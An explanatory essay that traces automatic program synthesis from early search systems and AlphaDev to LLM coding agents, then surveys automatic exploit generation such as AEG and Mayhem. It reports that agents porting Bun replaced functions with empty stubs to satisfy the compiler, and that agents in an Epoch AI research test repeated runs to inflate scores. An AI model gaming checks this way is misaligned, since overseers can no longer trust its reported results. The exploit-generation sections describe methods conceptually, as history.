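The essay's examples of what computers could already write were "dividing two numbers, reversing a string of letters, etc." It doesn't name a source, but the examples probably come from *Neural Program Synthesis with Priority Queue Training*, which came out in the same month and includes a reversal task and one called divide-2. If so, the first example is wrong, because the divide-2 task was to halve a single number, and none of the methods ever solved it.

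### Starting with more knowledge

Other researchers got further on useful tasks by giving the search more to start with.

One approach is to design a language in which the desired programs are short. Gulwani (2011), in *Automating String Processing in Spreadsheets Using Input-Output Examples*, did this for text editing, with a small language of simple text patterns, conditions and loops. Microsoft built this work into Excel 2013 as FlashFill. If a user shows that "Ada Lovelace" should become "A. Lovelace", the A could be the first letter, the first capital, or an A that appears in every answer. The method stores all the programs that fit the example in a compact form, so it doesn't have to run each one separately. A second example rules many of them out, and the method ranks the rest. The whole process takes a fraction of a second.

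FlashFill is fast because people had already worked out which operations text editing needs. It can't write a booking server, however long it runs, because its language can't express one. Bunel, Hausknecht and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Leveraging Grammar and Reinforcement Learning for Neural Program Synthesis* that extending such a system also takes a lot of expert work.

*DeepCoder* (2017) kept the restricted language but used a neural network to guide the search. The network takes the example inputs and outputs and predicts which functions the program is likely to contain. For example, if every output is in ascending order, the program probably sorts something. An ordinary search then tries the likely functions first. In a language with 30 functions, there are about 24 million possible programs that use five functions in a row, but only about 33,000 if the network can narrow the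 choice to eight functions. If the network excludes a function that the program needs, the search has to widen again. DeepCoder could solve the most basic problems from programming competition websites.

The network needs many solved problems to learn from. Researchers could produce these easily by generating random programs in the restricted language and running them, but the network would then learn what random programs look like, and those may not resemble the programs people want.

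Counterexample-guided synthesis addresses overfitting. A solver generates a program that fits the examples so far, and a checker looks for an input on which the program fails. If the checker finds one, that input is added to the examples and the solver generates another program. For example, if the solver's program reversed a list by swapping its first and last entries, the checker would return a four-entry list. If the checker covers every possible input and finds no failure, the program is correct.

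This method requires a complete specification in a form that the checker can reason about, and the solver still has to find the program. In *Synthesis of Sorting Kernels*, Ullrich and Hack (2024) tried it on routines that sort a fixed number of items, which have a very clear specification. Neither this method nor the other existing solvers and planners they tried could produce a routine for more than three items.

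### Reinforcement learning after a million examples

Bunel and colleagues combined sample programs with reinforcement learning. They used Karel, a teaching language in which a robot moves around a grid, turns, and picks up or puts down markers. Each task consisted of five pairs of grids showing the grid before and after the program ran, with a sixth pair held out as a test.

The team first trained a network to imitate a million sample programs. Its most likely program was correct on all six pairs 71.9% of the time. But imitation penalises correct programs that differ from the sample. For example, one program might put down a marker, move and turn left, four times over, while another repeats the same actions until it reaches a marker. On some grids the two do exactly the same thing, but training a network to imitate the first doesn't reward it for writing the second.

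The team therefore continued with reinforcement learning, giving a program a reward of 1 if it was correct on all six pairs and 0 otherwise. With a few refinements, this raised the success rate to 77.1%. The share of programs identical to the sample fell from 39.9% to 32.2%, as expected if the network was finding its own solutions.

An all-or-nothing reward worked here because the network already succeeded most of the time. Bunel and colleagues couldn't get good results with reinforcement learning from scratch. With only 10,000 sample programs, imitation alone reached 12.6%, and adding the simplest kind of reinforcement learning reduced this to zero. A version that compared the most likely programs, instead of drawing programs at random and often getting duplicates, doubled the imitation result to 25.3%.

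The gain from reinforcement learning was also limited. When each network could offer 50 programs, at least one was correct 86.4% of the time after imitation alone and 85.4% after the best reinforcement learning. So the training mostly moved correct programs to the top of the list, and did not make the network better at finding them.

Enforcing the language's grammar mattered less, because the network could learn it by itself with enough examples. With a million examples, a handwritten checker that blocked illegal symbols raised the success rate of imitation learning only from 71.9% to 72.1%, while a larger network reached 73.7%.

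### AlphaDev and the assembly game

The most direct transfer from board games came in 2023, when DeepMind adapted AlphaZero to write short routines in assembly language, the basic instructions that a processor carries out. *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023) describes the system, AlphaDev, which treats writing a routine as a single-player game.

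Each move adds one instruction to the program. The system then runs the unfinished program on test inputs, such as every possible order of three numbers, and compares the outputs with the correct ones. The network takes in the program so far and the current contents of memory and the processor's registers (its small, fast storage slots). As in AlphaZero, the network suggests moves and predicts the result, and both guide a tree search.

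The reward has two parts, correctness and speed. For simple routines, the team used the number of instructions as a proxy for speed. For routines that branch, where a shorter program is often not faster, they measured running time on real machines. Because measuring is slow, the network learned to predict running time, and the team had to time fewer than 0.002% of the programs.

So AlphaDev got feedback during the game, unlike a Go player. The team also helped by setting rules that removed many pointless moves. For instance, they banned two comparisons in a row and required the program to read memory in order.

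| Routine | AlphaDev's instructions | Human benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Sort exactly 3 items | 17 | 18 |
| Sort exactly 4 items | 28 | 28 |
| Sort exactly 5 items | 42 | 46 |
| Sort up to 3 items | 21 | 33 |
| Sort up to 4 items | 37 | 66 |
| Sort up to 5 items | 63 | 115 |
| Decode a number in Google's VarInt format | 27 | 31 |

Some of the savings came from a trick that programmers had missed. At one point, the standard routine finds the smallest of three numbers A, B and C. An earlier step already ensures that B is no larger than C, so comparing A and B is enough, which saves an instruction.

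The routines were useful as well as short. The VarInt decoder ran about three times as fast as the human version. DeepMind's sorting routines went into LLVM's standard C++ library, the first change to its sorting code in over a decade. They made sorting up to 70% faster for five items and about 1.7% faster for lists of more than 250,000, which the library sorts by breaking them into small pieces. Mankowitz and Michi (2023), in *AlphaDev discovers faster sorting algorithms*, also reported a 30% speed gain for part of a common hashing function, which helps programs look up data.

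The human benchmark was not always the best that people could do, though. *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev* (2023) describes a simple C++ routine for sorting three items that took about 4% less time than AlphaDev's. This was a single run with one compiler, so the exact difference means little. Other compilers turned the same routine into 18 instructions, one more than AlphaDev's, so the number of instructions is only a rough guide to speed, even for a routine this small.

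### How much of the success came from learning

Mankowitz and colleagues compared AlphaDev with a search that makes random changes to a program and usually keeps those that improve it. When both started from nothing, AlphaDev examined at most 12 million programs, while the random search examined up to 31 trillion and still failed to find the best routines. But when the random search started from a good human routine, it matched AlphaDev on sorting exactly three, four or five items with less computation, and fell behind only on the branching routines.

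Ullrich and Hack then showed that finding code to sort exactly three, four or five items didn't require a neural network. AlphaDev trained on DeepMind's specialised chips for up to two days. Ullrich and Hack's search was about a hundred times faster on an ordinary notebook computer.

The search for a program that sorts three numbers succeeded because it used a good measure of partial progress. Three numbers can arrive in six different orders, and a correct program must sort all six. The search can therefore run an unfinished program on all six and count how many different orders are left. Suppose four are left: 1 2 3, 1 3 2, 2 1 3 and 2 3 1. Putting the last two numbers in order reduces these to two, 1 2 3 and 2 1 3. The search prefers programs with few orders left and can drop those with far more than the others. It also rejects any program that overwrites one of the numbers, since no later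 instruction can bring that number back, and treats programs with identical effects as one.

People's understanding of sorting replaced what AlphaDev would otherwise have had to learn. This shortcut works only for sorting, so somebody would have to find a new one for each other kind of program.

### Why search from scratch stalled

Length was the most basic obstacle. *Stepping Stones to Inductive Synthesis of Low-Level Looping Programs* (2018) reports that trying programs in random order would take about 400 million attempts to solve its smallest task, finding the last zero in a list, which needs only about five instructions. A guided search needed less than a thousandth of that, but longer programs need better guidance. To prove that no routine for sorting three items has fewer than 17 instructions, DeepMind had to cover about 10³² programs, which took more than three days even with shortcuts.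 These programs had up to 16 instructions, so there were roughly 100 choices per instruction. At the same rate, there are about 10⁵⁶ programs of 28 instructions and 10¹²⁶ of 63, the length of AlphaDev's routine for sorting up to five items. Mankowitz and Michi acknowledged that the approach has limits as programs grow.

Specifications were another obstacle. The tasks researchers chose all had answers that a computer could check, and often grade. A new booking system has no list of correct answers to check against. Examples are easier to provide than a full specification, but they leave room for overfitting. Most programs have no small set of tests that proves them correct, but sorting a fixed number of items is an exception. A routine that only compares and moves the items, without any built-in numbers, is correct for every input if it can sort every possible order of them. That takes six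 tests for three items and 720 for six.

Writing an exploit is easier in some of these ways. Success is simple to check, and an exploit only has to work on its target, whereas a reversal program that works only on five lists is useless. But a graded score is harder to get. Abolafia and colleagues could measure how far an output was from TAC because they knew the correct output, but nobody can measure how far an attempt is from an exploit that doesn't exist yet.

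Most of these systems didn't apply what they learned on one task to the next. Abolafia and colleagues trained a new network for every task, so a network that had learned to reverse a list was no help with other problems. AlphaDev also started each routine from an empty program. The Karel network was an exception because it could write programs for thousands of different puzzles, but it needed a million sample programs to learn how. People had already written the samples that a similar network would need for ordinary programming languages.

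## How did AI get from short programs to large software?

Public websites such as GitHub hold a vast amount of code, along with tests, bug reports and arguments about what went wrong. Around 2020, AI companies began training large language models on this material. In 2021 the models could write single functions. In May 2026, dozens of copies of one model rewrote a program of half a million lines in 11 days.

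### A head start from human code

A language model treats text as a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In a program, a token might be a name, a bracket or the spaces at the start of a line. At each position in the training text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the model to increase

Σ log p(next token | the text before it)

Priority queue training increased almost the same sum, but over ten programs that its own network had happened to generate. A language model trains on millions of programs that people wrote for a purpose. It learns the programming language's grammar, the names programmers give things, and the usual way to open a file. Much of the training text is ordinary prose, so the model also learns how descriptions relate to programs, and a request in English can serve as the specification.

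The result is a strong prior, meaning a good idea of which programs are likely before the model has run any of them.

Imitation training favours code that looks like people's code, including its bugs, so developers then train the model with reinforcement learning. The model writes many solutions to a problem, a computer runs the tests, and training makes the passing solutions more likely. As with Karel, an all-or-nothing reward is good enough at this stage because the model already succeeds some of the time.

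Developers also changed what happens after training. An agent can write code, run it, read the errors and revise, for days if necessary. Error messages are much better feedback than a simple pass or fail. In a 1,000-line program, a message that correctly identifies the faulty line carries about 10 bits of information, whereas pass or fail carries at most one.

### How much a good prior is worth

The numbers in this illustration are invented. Suppose that exactly one program of 500 tokens is correct, and that the model gives its tokens an average probability of 0.98. The average here is the geometric mean, the number that gives the probability of the whole program when multiplied by itself 500 times:

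0.98⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.000041

If the model writes independent attempts from scratch, it needs an average of about 24,000 (1/0.000041) to get one completely right, which is a modest job for a computer. At an average probability of 0.90 per token, the expected number of attempts rises to 8 × 10²². With no prior and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the model would have about 10²³⁴⁹ programs to choose from.

Now suppose the program has ten parts of 50 tokens each, and each part has its own test, so the model can finish one part before starting the next. The last column of the table shows how much the model then has to write.

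| Average probability per token | Attempts at the whole program | Tokens written in total | Tokens written if each part has a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 8 × 10²² | 4 × 10²⁵ | 97,000 |
| 0.98 | 24,000 | 12 million | 1,400 |
| 0.99 | 150 | 76,000 | 830 |
| 0.999 | 1.6 | 820 | 530 |

Either raising the average from 0.90 to 0.98 or adding a test for each part turns a hopeless search into an easy one.

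Very different programs can have the same average token probability. If 499 tokens are certain and the last has a one in 24,000 chance, the geometric mean is 0.98. Real code falls between this case and one where every token has a probability of 0.98. Closing brackets and repeated names are nearly certain, and the difficulty is in a few decisions.

The illustration is too pessimistic in two ways. First, many different programs are correct, since renaming a variable in a correct program produces another. If 1,000 versions were correct and equally likely, the model would need about 24 attempts instead of 24,000. Second, an agent fixes a wrong line instead of discarding the whole program.

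However, the illustration assumes that something recognises the correct program when it appears and that the model has understood the request. If the model has misunderstood, the correct program may be far less probable, and drawing more samples hardly helps.

### From exercises to bug reports

Chen, Tworek and colleagues at OpenAI tested the new approach in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). They trained a model called Codex on 159 gigabytes of Python from GitHub and wrote HumanEval, a set of 164 short exercises, each with an English description and tests. GPT-3, a general text model, solved none of them. Codex solved 28.8% with one attempt at each exercise and 70.2% with a hundred. If every exercise had been equally hard, a hundred attempts with a 28.8% chance of success each would have solved practically all of them, so the model's prior must have been much worse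 than average on a good share of the exercises.

*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022), by Li, Choi and colleagues at DeepMind, took repeated attempts much further. For each programming-contest problem, AlphaCode generated up to a million candidate programs and ran them on the few examples in the problem statement, which eliminated about 99%. It then grouped the remaining programs by behaviour and submitted at most ten. In ten contests on the website Codeforces, it ranked on average in the top 54.3%, close to the middle of the human competitors.

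Contest problems are short and self-contained, unlike most programming work. For *SWE-bench* (2023), Jimenez, Yang and colleagues collected 2,294 bug reports and feature requests from 12 Python projects. A model had to change the project's code so that the developers' own tests passed. The best model at the time, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved 1.96% of them, but it had to write each change in one attempt without running any code. A year later, members of the same team built SWE-agent, which let a model look through the files, edit them and run tests. It solved 12.5%, compared with 3.8% for the best earlier system that worked without such feedback.

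Digital Applied (2026) reports that by June 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 95.0% on SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked subset of SWE-bench. The software around a model still affects its results. In the same article, one model's results varied by about 5 percentage points across three agent programs.

### Rebuilding a program from its behaviour

In *MirrorCode*, a benchmark that the research group Epoch AI developed with the evaluation group METR, an AI agent must write a whole program, whereas fixing a bug usually means changing a few lines of one that already works. The agent gets the documentation, some example tests and an existing program that it can run but whose code it can't read. It must write its own version from scratch, without internet access. The 25 target programs include Unix utilities, compression tools and interpreters for programming languages.

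Each target has hundreds or thousands of tests, and the new program must produce exactly the same output as the original on every one. Epoch AI hides an average of 34% of the tests, because an agent given all of them could pass by storing the answers in a table. Such a program would be much like the small ones that handled the first five cases and got the sixth wrong. Scoring runs on a separate system without the original program, so the new program can't call the original. When the developers told an agent to cheat, its attempt failed.

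Although the final score is all-or-nothing, the agent can run the visible tests as often as it likes and see which ones fail. It can also run the original program on any input to see the correct output.

When Epoch AI published the full benchmark in mid-2026, Claude Opus 4.7 led with 56%, and every model failed the most complex tasks, as The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports. The developers estimated that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30% and managed only simpler programs, such as a calendar utility, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI have released stronger models since, so the best score possible by the end of the year was probably higher than 56%. Epoch AI's current leaderboard drops the smallest programs and uses different limits on time and computing, so its scores aren't directly comparable with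 the earlier ones.

One of the targets was gotree, a biology toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI thinks an engineer without AI would need between 2 and 17 weeks. The best versions failed only one of 2,001 tests, on date annotations, so gotree remains unsolved under the benchmark's rule. The longest run took 19 days and cost $2,600.

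The target programs are open-source, so the models have probably seen the originals in training and could be partly recalling them. Epoch AI checked for this and found that models rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of having memorised, and failed on others they had partly memorised. Memorisation may have helped, but it doesn't explain most of the results.

Mercor's *ProgramBench* sets a similar task with 100 programs, and the highest listed score is 4.3%. Some of its targets are very large, including the video tool FFmpeg and the database SQLite. The agent also gets only the program and its documentation, without the example tests that MirrorCode provides. Either difference could explain much of the gap.

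### Moving Bun and Copilot to a new language

Engineers have also used agents to rewrite large programs that people depend on. Bun, which runs JavaScript outside a web browser, is downloaded over 22 million times a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, had written it in Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory by hand, and was tired of the resulting crashes and leaks. Many came from the kind of memory error that attackers exploit. The compiler for another language, Rust, rejects most such errors before the program can run. But Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, and Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, estimates that a rewrite by hand would have taken three engineers about a year.

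Sumner, who works at Anthropic, used an early version of Claude Fable 5. The work went roughly as follows:

1. Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Bun's Zig patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide.
2. After a trial on 3 files, agents translated all 1,448. One agent wrote each file, two others looked for mistakes, and another applied the corrections.
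3. The compiler found about 16,000 errors. Up to 64 agents worked through them, component by component.
4. Agents ran Bun's existing tests and fixed whatever failed. Within two days of the first full run, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23.

At its fastest, this process produced 1,300 lines a minute, none of which worked at first. The code could be fixed because the compiler gave the location of each error and the number of failing tests showed how much work was left. Bun's tests are written in TypeScript, so they could check the Rust version without being translated.

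The agents also found ways to satisfy the feedback without doing the intended work, as the robot vacuum cleaner did by driving backwards. When Sumner asked for every component to compile, they replaced troublesome functions with empty ones, which compile but do nothing. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem had stopped a few hours later.

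The port took 11 days and cost about $165,000 at list prices. All the tests passed, and Anthropic has used the new version in its Claude Code product since June 2026. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes a common problem that the port's speed avoided. While engineers rewrite a program by hand, their colleagues keep adding features to the old one, so a nine-month estimate can turn into two years or more.

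Even so, the port introduced 19 known faults, which the team has since fixed. Bun's tests, which make almost 1.4 million checks on one type of computer, did not detect these faults. In one case, an agent left a placeholder value that lowered the number of long filenames Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and some real projects exceeded that limit. In another, a line looked the same in both languages, but Rust drops that kind of line from finished builds, so a necessary step never ran.

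GitHub took a more gradual approach to rewriting the software that runs its Copilot agent. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports that the move from TypeScript took about 14.5 weeks and 128 sets of changes. The old and new code ran side by side, and GitHub kept releasing new versions throughout. The new code came to 800,000 lines of Rust, and Toub (2026) says in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* that a rewrite of this size wasn't affordable before agents. Headlines credited the rewrite to one engineer and $120,000 of AI use, an account that Jovanović (2026) sets out to correct in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*. The $120,000 isn't the full cost, because people also reviewed the changes.

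### Tasks without a ready specification

Porting a program is close to an ideal task for an agent, because the old program's behavior fully specifies what the new one should do, and its tests catch most of the mistakes. MirrorCode withholds the source code but still lets the agent check how the original program behaves. Researchers can also produce such tasks in bulk for training, which is the subject of *ProgramGym* (2026).

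New software has no such reference. For example, someone has to decide what a hotel's new booking system should do if two guests try to book the last room at the same moment. An agent can make a sensible guess because it has seen many booking systems, but if the hotel wanted something else, no existing test will show the mistake.

Work inside a company is often like this, because many of the rules exist only there. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) tested agents on ten tasks from companies' private code, such as correcting bills and calculating taxes. Claude Fable 5.1 scored highest, at 38.8%, which would be 31 successes in 80 attempts if Specific Labs divided its 640 runs equally among the eight systems. Ten tasks are too few for a precise estimate, but the score is far below the 95% that an earlier version of the model reached on public bug reports.

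Human review can also supply the missing specification. Over ten months, Microsoft had an agent propose 878 changes to the core of .NET, its software platform. Engineers accepted 535 (61%).

Research is harder still, because nobody knows in advance what the answer looks like. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked two agents to invent a better way to train language models. The agents could use 3,000 hours of computing on graphics chips. Epoch AI compared their results with a recently published method the models had never seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

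OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15% after allowing for how much its method slowed training. Even this gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Claude Fable 5 achieved no improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical runs and kept the best results, although both had noted that this would inflate their scores. Training results vary by chance, and if that variation is normally distributed, the best of ten identical runs scores on average about one and a half standard deviations above the mean.

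These agents had a graded score, so a lack of partial credit can't explain the failure. But the score was noisy, and every measurement required a training run, whereas Bun's agents could get thousands of precise error messages from a single check. The prior also helped less. It comes from existing work and may give a low probability to the step that makes a method new. Similarly, in autonomous research runs by the AI company Prime Intellect, the ingredients that worked all resembled published ones.

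Two newer models had probably seen the human method in training, but neither matched it. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score among the models by rebuilding part of the method, and Fable 5.1 tried to implement it but gave up after several bad results. Owen and Bye conclude that implementing ideas is a bottleneck, as well as coming up with them. The experiment covers only one invention, however, and they expect rapid progress.

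OpenAI's own records show the same unevenness across a much wider range of work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how often agents finish researchers' tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the estimates:

| Type of task | Period | Success without human help |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2–4 hours | March 2026 | 23% |
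| | October 2026 | 46% |
| Would take a person 4–8 hours | March 2026 | 13% |
| | October 2026 | 35% |
| Watching training runs for problems | August to mid-October 2026 | 79% |
| Writing the code that runs finished models | August to mid-October 2026 | 25% |

OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they give agents, so the rise since March doesn't measure ability alone. If the tasks are now harder, the rise understates how much the agents have improved.

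Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, presents the 25% as a weakness in core software engineering. That conclusion is too broad, given what agents did with Bun. Code that runs finished models has to be fast on expensive hardware as well as correct, and tests that check only the output would not measure speed.

### What the small tasks failed to predict

In 2018, program length looked like the main barrier because the number of possible programs grows so fast with length. Bun now has about 780,000 lines of Rust. The number of possible programs does grow that fast, but the difficulty of finding a working one depends on how many a system has to try.

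A strong prior alone would not have been enough for a program of this size. At ten tokens a line, Bun has about 7.8 million tokens. Even if a model gave each correct token an average probability of 0.9999, the chance of getting them all right in one attempt would be about one in 10³³⁹. Agents succeeded because they could use the compiler and the tests to correct one mistake without disturbing everything else. The small experiments rarely combined a prior with feedback and the ability to edit a program. Priority queue training had graded feedback but no prior, while the Karel network had a prior but couldn't run a program, see what went wrong and edit it.

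Most early systems also started afresh on each task, so they showed little about how much one task could help with another. A language model is trained once, and what it learns about opening files from a million unrelated programs is available for every later task.

A beginner at programming, unlike a beginner at Go, fails at almost every attempt. Learning from human code got models past that stage, and reinforcement learning became useful afterwards. AlphaGo Zero's success without human games may have led people to expect, wrongly, that human examples would be unnecessary for programming too.

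The small experiments were a better guide to how these systems fail. The empty functions in Bun and the repeated training runs at Epoch AI are larger examples of the same failure as the small programs that passed every training test without solving the task.

AI programming advanced by learning from human code, not through trial and error alone, the method imagined in the 2018 essay. The public text from which models learned to write ordinary software also contains decades of vulnerability reports, explanations of attacks and published exploits, so a language model doesn't start from scratch at breaking into software either.

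## What could automatic exploit generation do before language models?

In 2011, ten years before Codex, a system at Carnegie Mellon University found flaws in real programs and wrote working exploits for them. It translated paths through a program into logical formulas and used a solver to find an input that satisfied them, without learning from data or experience. This worked very well on a few simple kinds of flaw and hardly at all on the rest, largely because of what an exploit is.

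### Programming a machine that nobody designed

The idea of a corrupted program as a "weird machine" comes from exploit writers. Dullien (2011) credits the researcher Sergey Bratus with the term, which Dullien later defined precisely in *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability* (2017).

Software has a set of states that make sense to its programmer. For the hotel's booking server, these are the possible lists of bookings, and a new booking moves the server to a longer list. The server stores the list as numbers in memory, but most combinations of numbers don't correspond to any list of bookings. Some of these combinations occur briefly during an update, and Dullien calls the rest weird states. If an attacker uses a flaw to push the server into a weird state, each request still runs the code for adding or changing a booking. That code can have quite different effects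 on corrupted memory, so the attacker can use requests as the instructions of a program.

Dullien shows how this works with a small server that stores up to 5,000 secrets, each with a password. Anyone who sends the right password gets the secret, and the server deletes the record. The attacker can also flip a single bit of the server's memory at any moment.

One version of the server keeps its records in a linked list. Each record holds a password, a secret and a link to the next record. The attacker stores a few records and then flips a bit in one link so that the link points one place too far along. The server then reads a record from the wrong starting point and treats one of the attacker's secrets as a password. When the attacker sends that secret as a password, the server deletes the misread record. Because of the corrupted link, the deletion overwrites the victim's password with a number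 the attacker can predict. The attacker sends that number and receives the victim's secret.

The other version keeps its records in fixed places, without links. Dullien proves that the same bit flip then gives an attacker no more than the equivalent of about 10,000 extra guesses at the password, out of 4.3 billion possibilities. Only one of the two servers is exploitable, even though users couldn't tell them apart, so it is unsurprising that experts often misjudge whether a flaw matters. Dullien compares a vulnerability to "an assembly language for a computer that has never been programmed before".

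A weird machine's instructions differ from one flaw to the next, unlike the eight fixed BF symbols used in priority queue training. Bratus, Locasto and colleagues (2011), in *Exploit Programming*, divide exploit writing into three steps: finding where inputs can affect the target's internal state, reducing those effects to usable primitives, and combining the primitives into a program. They considered the last two steps a craft that people already understood well.

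They also regard a working exploit as a proof that the target can do something its users thought impossible. In the days of plain-text email, people who knew computers laughed at a hoax about a message that harmed anyone who read it. A few years later, email programs began to run code contained in messages, which made such a message possible.

### Asking a solver for an exploit

Suppose that the hotel's server ignores every request that doesn't begin with BOOK. Random typing on a 96-character keyboard would take about 85 million attempts to get past this check. Symbolic execution gets past it at once. This technique runs a program on an input whose characters are unknowns, like x and y in algebra, and records what must be true of them for the program to take a particular path through its code. A solver then looks for values that fit. For the path that leads to the server's flaw, the conditions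 might be:

(characters 1 to 4 are BOOK) ∧ (the name is longer than 64 characters)

Here ∧ means "and". Most inputs that meet both conditions only crash the server. In an exploit, the characters that land on the return address must also form the address of instructions that do what the attacker wants. Avgerinos, Cha and colleagues (2011), in *AEG*, express the whole problem as

Bug(x) ∧ Exploit(x)

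where x is the input. Any x that makes both parts true is an exploit.

Their system, also called AEG, works through five steps:

1. It explores paths through the program's source code until it reaches an operation that breaks a safety rule, such as writing past the end of a reserved space.
2. The solver produces an ordinary input that follows the same path.
3. AEG runs the compiled program on this input and records where everything is in memory, because the source code doesn't show that.
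4. It adds the exploit conditions, using the recorded addresses, and calls the solver again. If there is no solution, it tries different attack code from a collection of about 20 pieces, or goes back to looking for flaws.
5. It runs the program with the finished exploit and checks whether a command shell opens, from which an attacker could run anything.

AEG used attack instructions that people had prepared in advance, so its solver only had to produce an input that would make the target program run them.

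Avgerinos and colleagues reported 16 exploits in 14 open-source projects, including two for previously unknown flaws. Nine of the 16 took less than 20 seconds each, and the slowest took 21 minutes. These numbers don't give a success rate, because the team picked the projects from public lists of known vulnerabilities. The two new flaws were also minor. An attacker could reach them only through settings passed to the program by a user on the same machine, and the team admits that such attacks are "not terribly exciting".

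### Why the number of paths explodes

A formula covers every input that follows one path, which takes far less work than trying inputs one at a time. But each yes-or-no decision in a program may double the number of paths, so n independent decisions give 2ⁿ paths. The last column of the table assumes that a computer can check a thousand paths a second.

| Independent decisions | Paths | Time to check them all |
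|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 1 second |
| 20 | 1 million | 17 minutes |
| 40 | 1.1 trillion | 35 years |
| 60 | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 37 million years |

Loops add more paths. A loop that copies text one character at a time may stop after any character, so a text of up to 42 unknown characters produces about 42 separate paths in that loop alone.

AEG reduced the number of paths by ignoring inputs that were unlikely to be exploits. It estimated from the source code how long an input had to be to overflow the program's largest reserved space, and considered only inputs of that length. This left one path through the copying loop instead of 42. With this shortcut, AEG could find almost three times as many exploitable flaws within the 10,000-second time limit.

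AEG produced ten of the 16 exploits without hints from a person. Four of these needed no restriction on the input, and six depended on the length shortcut. For another five exploits, a person had to supply part of the input, such as the @ sign in an email address. The last one required a complete sample request, because AEG otherwise got stuck trying every arrangement of spaces and line breaks. KLEE, the general symbolic execution tool on which the team built AEG, detected only one of the flaws by itself.

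AEG also ranked the unfinished paths and explored the most promising first. It moved a path up the ranking if the path already contained a harmless mistake, on the theory that a programmer who miscounts the space a string needs once will probably do so again. In the program tipxd, a harmless off-by-one error came before an exploitable flaw on the same path. The ranking works like a crude graded reward, based on people's experience of where bugs occur.

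### The simplifying assumptions

AEG was fast partly because it left out most of what makes exploits difficult:

- It handled only two kinds of flaw. One is an overflow on the stack, the part of memory that holds return addresses. The other is a mistake that lets an outsider supply the formatting instructions for printed text.
- It made no general attempt to get past address randomisation or the ban on executing data. One of its techniques could cope with a randomised stack, but only if the system's standard library stayed in a fixed place.
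- It needed the program's source code.
- Each exploit fitted one compiled version of the program on Linux, and could fail if somebody used a different compiler.

Fourteen of the 16 exploits were local, meaning the attacker could already run programs on the machine. The other two worked over a network.

The team's next system, Mayhem, did not need source code. Of the 52 bugs in the Debian experiment, the researchers determined by hand that five would let an attacker take control. *Automatic Exploit Generation* reports that Mayhem exploited four of the five, each in 28 seconds or less. It failed on the fifth because one condition in the formula overwhelmed the solver. The condition turned out to be unnecessary, and after the team deleted it, Mayhem finished in under five seconds. Mayhem could therefore fail for reasons unrelated to how hard a flaw was to exploit.

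Brumley (2018), in *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy*, describes a much larger run on 37,391 Debian programs. Mayhem found 13,875 new bugs and wrote 250 exploits that opened a command shell, at a cost of 28 cents per bug and $21 per exploit. Fewer than 2% of the bugs led to an exploit. AI agents in *ExploitGym* cost far more, at hundreds of dollars per working exploit, but they were assigned particular flaws, many of them hard, while Mayhem could take the easiest flaws from tens of thousands of programs.

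Other researchers built Q, a tool that took an exploit for an undefended system and rebuilt it to get past both randomisation and the ban on executing data. Randomisation at the time left part of most programs in a fixed place, and Q needed only about 20 kilobytes of this fixed code.

Large programs were still too difficult for automatic exploit generation. In 2013 the Carnegie Mellon team considered Internet Explorer and Adobe Reader too hard for Mayhem, because the flaws in those programs lay too deep for symbolic execution to reach. Programs that expect a long exchange of messages, or that scramble their input with a hash function, were also difficult.

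### The Cyber Grand Challenge

DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested the state of the art in August 2016 with a contest between automated hacking systems in Las Vegas. More than 100 groups had registered, and seven reached the final, competing for nearly $4 million in prizes, according to DARPA's *“Mayhem” Declared Preliminary Winner of Historic Cyber Grand Challenge* (2016). Each group's system had to find flaws in unfamiliar compiled programs, exploit them in its opponents' copies and patch its own copies, without human help.

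The programs ran on DECREE, an operating system that DARPA had built for the competition. It offered only a handful of basic services, such as sending and receiving data or reserving memory, whereas AEG had to model about 70 Linux services. Having so few services to model spared the competitors much tedious work and let them concentrate on the analysis. Because their exploits were built for DECREE, none would run on a normal computer.

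The score for each program in each round was

availability × security × evaluation × 100

as fuzyll, in *The Only Winning Move*, found in the event's brochure, after the live broadcast had displayed two contradictory formulas. Availability measured whether a system's patched program still worked and how much the patch slowed it down. Security depended on whether opponents could exploit it, and evaluation on success in exploiting theirs. Because the three parts multiply, a patch that stopped a program from working scored nothing, however secure the result. Brumley, whose company entered Mayhem, says that if a patch slowed a program by more than 5%, it could be better to keep running the flawed original.

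Mayhem won the $2 million first prize, although Computerworld reported that it was out of action for most of the last 30 of about 95 rounds. Its early lead presumably helped, as did a scoring system in which leaving a program alone was often a decent choice.

About two thirds of the bugs Mayhem found came from fuzzing, which means running a program on many altered inputs and watching for crashes. Symbolic execution found the rest. The two worked best together, because symbolic execution could find an input that passed a difficult check, and the fuzzer could then try thousands of variations of it on the code after the check. *The Coming Era of AlphaHacking?* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2018) points out that such combinations avoid some of the path explosion but don't solve it.

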